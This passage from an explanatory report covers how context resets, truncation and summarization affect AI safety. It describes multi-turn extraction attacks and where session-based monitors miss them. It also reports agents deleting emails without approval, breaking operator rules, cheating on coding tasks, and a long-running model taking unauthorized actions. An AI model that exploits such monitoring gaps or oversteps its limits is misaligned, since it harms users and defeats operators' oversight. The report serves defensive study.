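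### What attackers and monitors can remember

A reset can hamper an attacker who has spent several turns building up to a request, but it can also leave the defender with less evidence. In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) simulated attacks on a company assistant that could read internal documents and emails. The attacker's prompts looked harmless one by one but gradually revealed confidential information. In one case, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns.

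A cap of five turns would have divided this attack into four sessions. That would have stopped the attacker only if the attack depended on the assistant remembering earlier turns, because the attacker could keep the answers and use them to choose the next question. A reset can also hinder the defense more than the attack, since a monitor that examined each session separately would have seen only five harmless-looking questions at a time.

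Balashov and colleagues built a detector that looks for suspicious patterns across a sequence of prompts and replies. It rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless sequence 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a simpler classifier. These results come from a simulation, and real employees' questions may be harder to tell apart from attacks.

An operator can clear the history the chatbot reads and still let a separate program examine the whole transcript. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, built at the security company Zscaler. In a test on 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. In everyday use, where attacks are much rarer, a larger share of its alarms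 would be false.

This detector reads only the latest 24 messages, or 12 turns, and at most 256 tokens of each message. A threat made in the third turn would be outside its input by the fifteenth. A monitor that covers several sessions would need a longer record or notes like OpenAI's, and users who clear a chat for privacy may object to either.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

Agents are models that work through a task with tools such as a file system or an email account, sometimes for hours. Their input fills up with the results of their own actions, so operators can't reset them without losing the work. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction (replacing earlier context with a summary) as a routine part of long tasks, typically starting well before the context window is full. The safety of agents can therefore depend on what a summary leaves out.

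*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on a reported incident in which an agent deleted emails. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but wait for the user's approval before acting. Before compaction, it deleted no emails in 100 sessions. After compaction and a prompt to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30.

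The summary preserved the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the rule was missing (37%). When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. It probably didn't fall further because some summaries had already changed the agent's task from suggesting deletions to making them.

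In broader tests, the methods that Wang and colleagues compared kept only 17% of users' rules on average. The design probably exaggerated the loss, because the researchers created long chat histories by joining an average of 128 unrelated conversations, and a model summarizing them might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, which the researchers tested without joining conversations.

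Truncation to the latest five turns did worst, preserving almost none of the rules the researchers had placed in the first message. In Huang and colleagues' test, though, a history with just the latest exchange had often been good enough, so an operator who measures only the quality of replies could conclude that truncation is harmless.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, linked the violations more directly to the missing rule. Chen gave seven models rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break one of them. With the full history, the models never broke a rule. After one compaction they broke the rule 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Compaction removed almost two-thirds of the rules' effect.

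GLM-5.1, one of the models, broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it. It also never broke the rule with a long, uncompressed history, so the failures came from deleting the rule, not from the length of the conversation.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models usually refuse anyway, such as destroying a company's live database. This suggests that compaction threatens local instructions much more than the safety behavior that models learn in training. Chen also used very short summaries. The rule survived 23% of the time with a 15-word limit and 88% of the time with a 300-word limit, so less drastic compaction should cause fewer violations.

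An operator can protect its own rules fairly easily. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which compaction didn't change, and they stayed at zero when Chen reinserted the rule after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Rules that a user adds during a conversation are harder to protect, because something has to recognize them first. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract such rules and attach them to the summary. The program preserved more than 90% of them.

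### Stronger agents and repeated compaction

More capable agents also lose rules when their history is summarized. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had several commercial models rebuild existing computer programs from scratch. The instructions contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

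Each summary replaces the one before it, so a rule omitted from one summary can't reappear in later ones. If every compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first, about 2.9 of the three rules would have been lost by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, largely because the models differed. Summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules with GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.6. An operator can't assume that a number of compactions that is safe for one model is safe for another.

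The problem barely showed in the agents' scores. For the two models with the largest context windows, performance was similar whether compaction happened often or rarely. An agent can reread the files it has written to find out what it was building, but those files don't contain the rules about how to build it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can still complete its task after compaction, but an agent could pass such a test even if compaction had removed every prohibition.

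Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries preserved 81% of users' requirements, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests. They omitted only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work, which are often the important ones for safety.

However, the missing rules didn't explain why some agents cheated in this study, because the cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the input. Some of the omissions could be a result of the cheating, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

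Operators can reduce the loss by keeping selected text word for word instead of summarizing it. *RECAP* (2026) uses a design that keeps the original task prompt and the latest step in the input this way. This would have preserved the three rules against cheating, since they were part of that prompt. It wouldn't preserve an instruction that the user gave halfway through.

### Instructions and monitoring in long runs

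OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports similar forgetting. During limited internal use, a model that could work on its own for very long periods took actions that users hadn't authorized, and OpenAI paused access. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It doesn't attribute this to compaction, so the instructions may have been missing from the input, or the models may have neglected them while they were still there.

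OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions instead of limiting the length of the runs, and reported that the model then stayed aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Like a turn cap, the monitor interrupts the work, but it does so because of what the model has done, and the user can resume without losing the history.

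This kind of monitor needs the earlier steps for the same reason a chat monitor does. OpenAI observed that each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to something the user would never have approved. A context reset between steps would have helped hide where the sequence was leading, unless the monitor kept its own record.

When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no numbers and had been using the new system for only several weeks. It also acknowledged that the first version interrupted work too often. A limit based on content can therefore have some of a cap's drawbacks if the monitor raises too many false alarms.

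### How persistent memory undoes a reset

Suppose a chatbot with persistent memory has spent 30 turns agreeing that a user has discovered a new branch of mathematics. A reset deletes those replies, but if the service has saved a note that the user "discovered a new branch of mathematics", the next session starts with that claim in the model's input as an established fact. The model no longer has its old replies to imitate, but it also can't check the argument behind the claim.

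Even a short note could influence the new session. Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of old replies often worked as well as the full replies, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, restating a single rule more than halved the number of sessions with unwanted deletions. The summaries and the rule were useful information, so these results are only indirect evidence about mistaken beliefs. But true and false claims both enter the model as text in the same input, so a false claim can probably survive a reset as easily as a true one, such as a food preference.

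The wording of the note probably matters. Writing that the user "believes he has discovered a new branch of mathematics", rather than that he "discovered" one, leaves room for doubt. A service could test this by starting the same conversation with each version and with no note, then comparing how often the chatbot endorses the claim.

Turning memory off after a reset would prevent this, but could also remove a record of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI describes its safety summaries as separate from general personalization and long-term memory, so in principle a service could drop the mathematical discovery and keep the warning. But the two can be hard to separate. For example, a user's belief that an AI company has killed their chatbot companion is part of a delusion, but could also be a warning of violence.

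### Ways of cutting or supplementing the history

The methods below address different losses, so an operator may need several of them. A full reset removes the most harmful material, but it is safest when the system prompt contains the operator's rules and a separate note preserves serious warnings. Even with both, the user has to restate the task.

| Method | What it removes | What it keeps | Main risks |
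|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | The whole conversation, including bad replies | The system prompt; persistent memory, if it is on | A dangerous request can look ordinary; the user may forget to restate something important; memory can restore a false belief |
| Truncation | The oldest turns | The latest turns and, usually, the system prompt | Early rules and disclosures disappear first, while recent bad replies remain |
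| Compaction | The exact wording of older turns | A summary, sometimes with the latest steps or the original task | The summary may preserve the goal but omit prohibitions, and repeated compaction adds to the loss |
| Repeated system prompt | Nothing | The whole conversation, with a fresh copy of the operator's rules | Bad replies continue to influence the model; the prompt doesn't include rules that the user added |
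| Safety notes | Nothing; they supplement the other methods | A short record of serious warnings | Notes can be wrong, expire too early or miss risks outside their categories |
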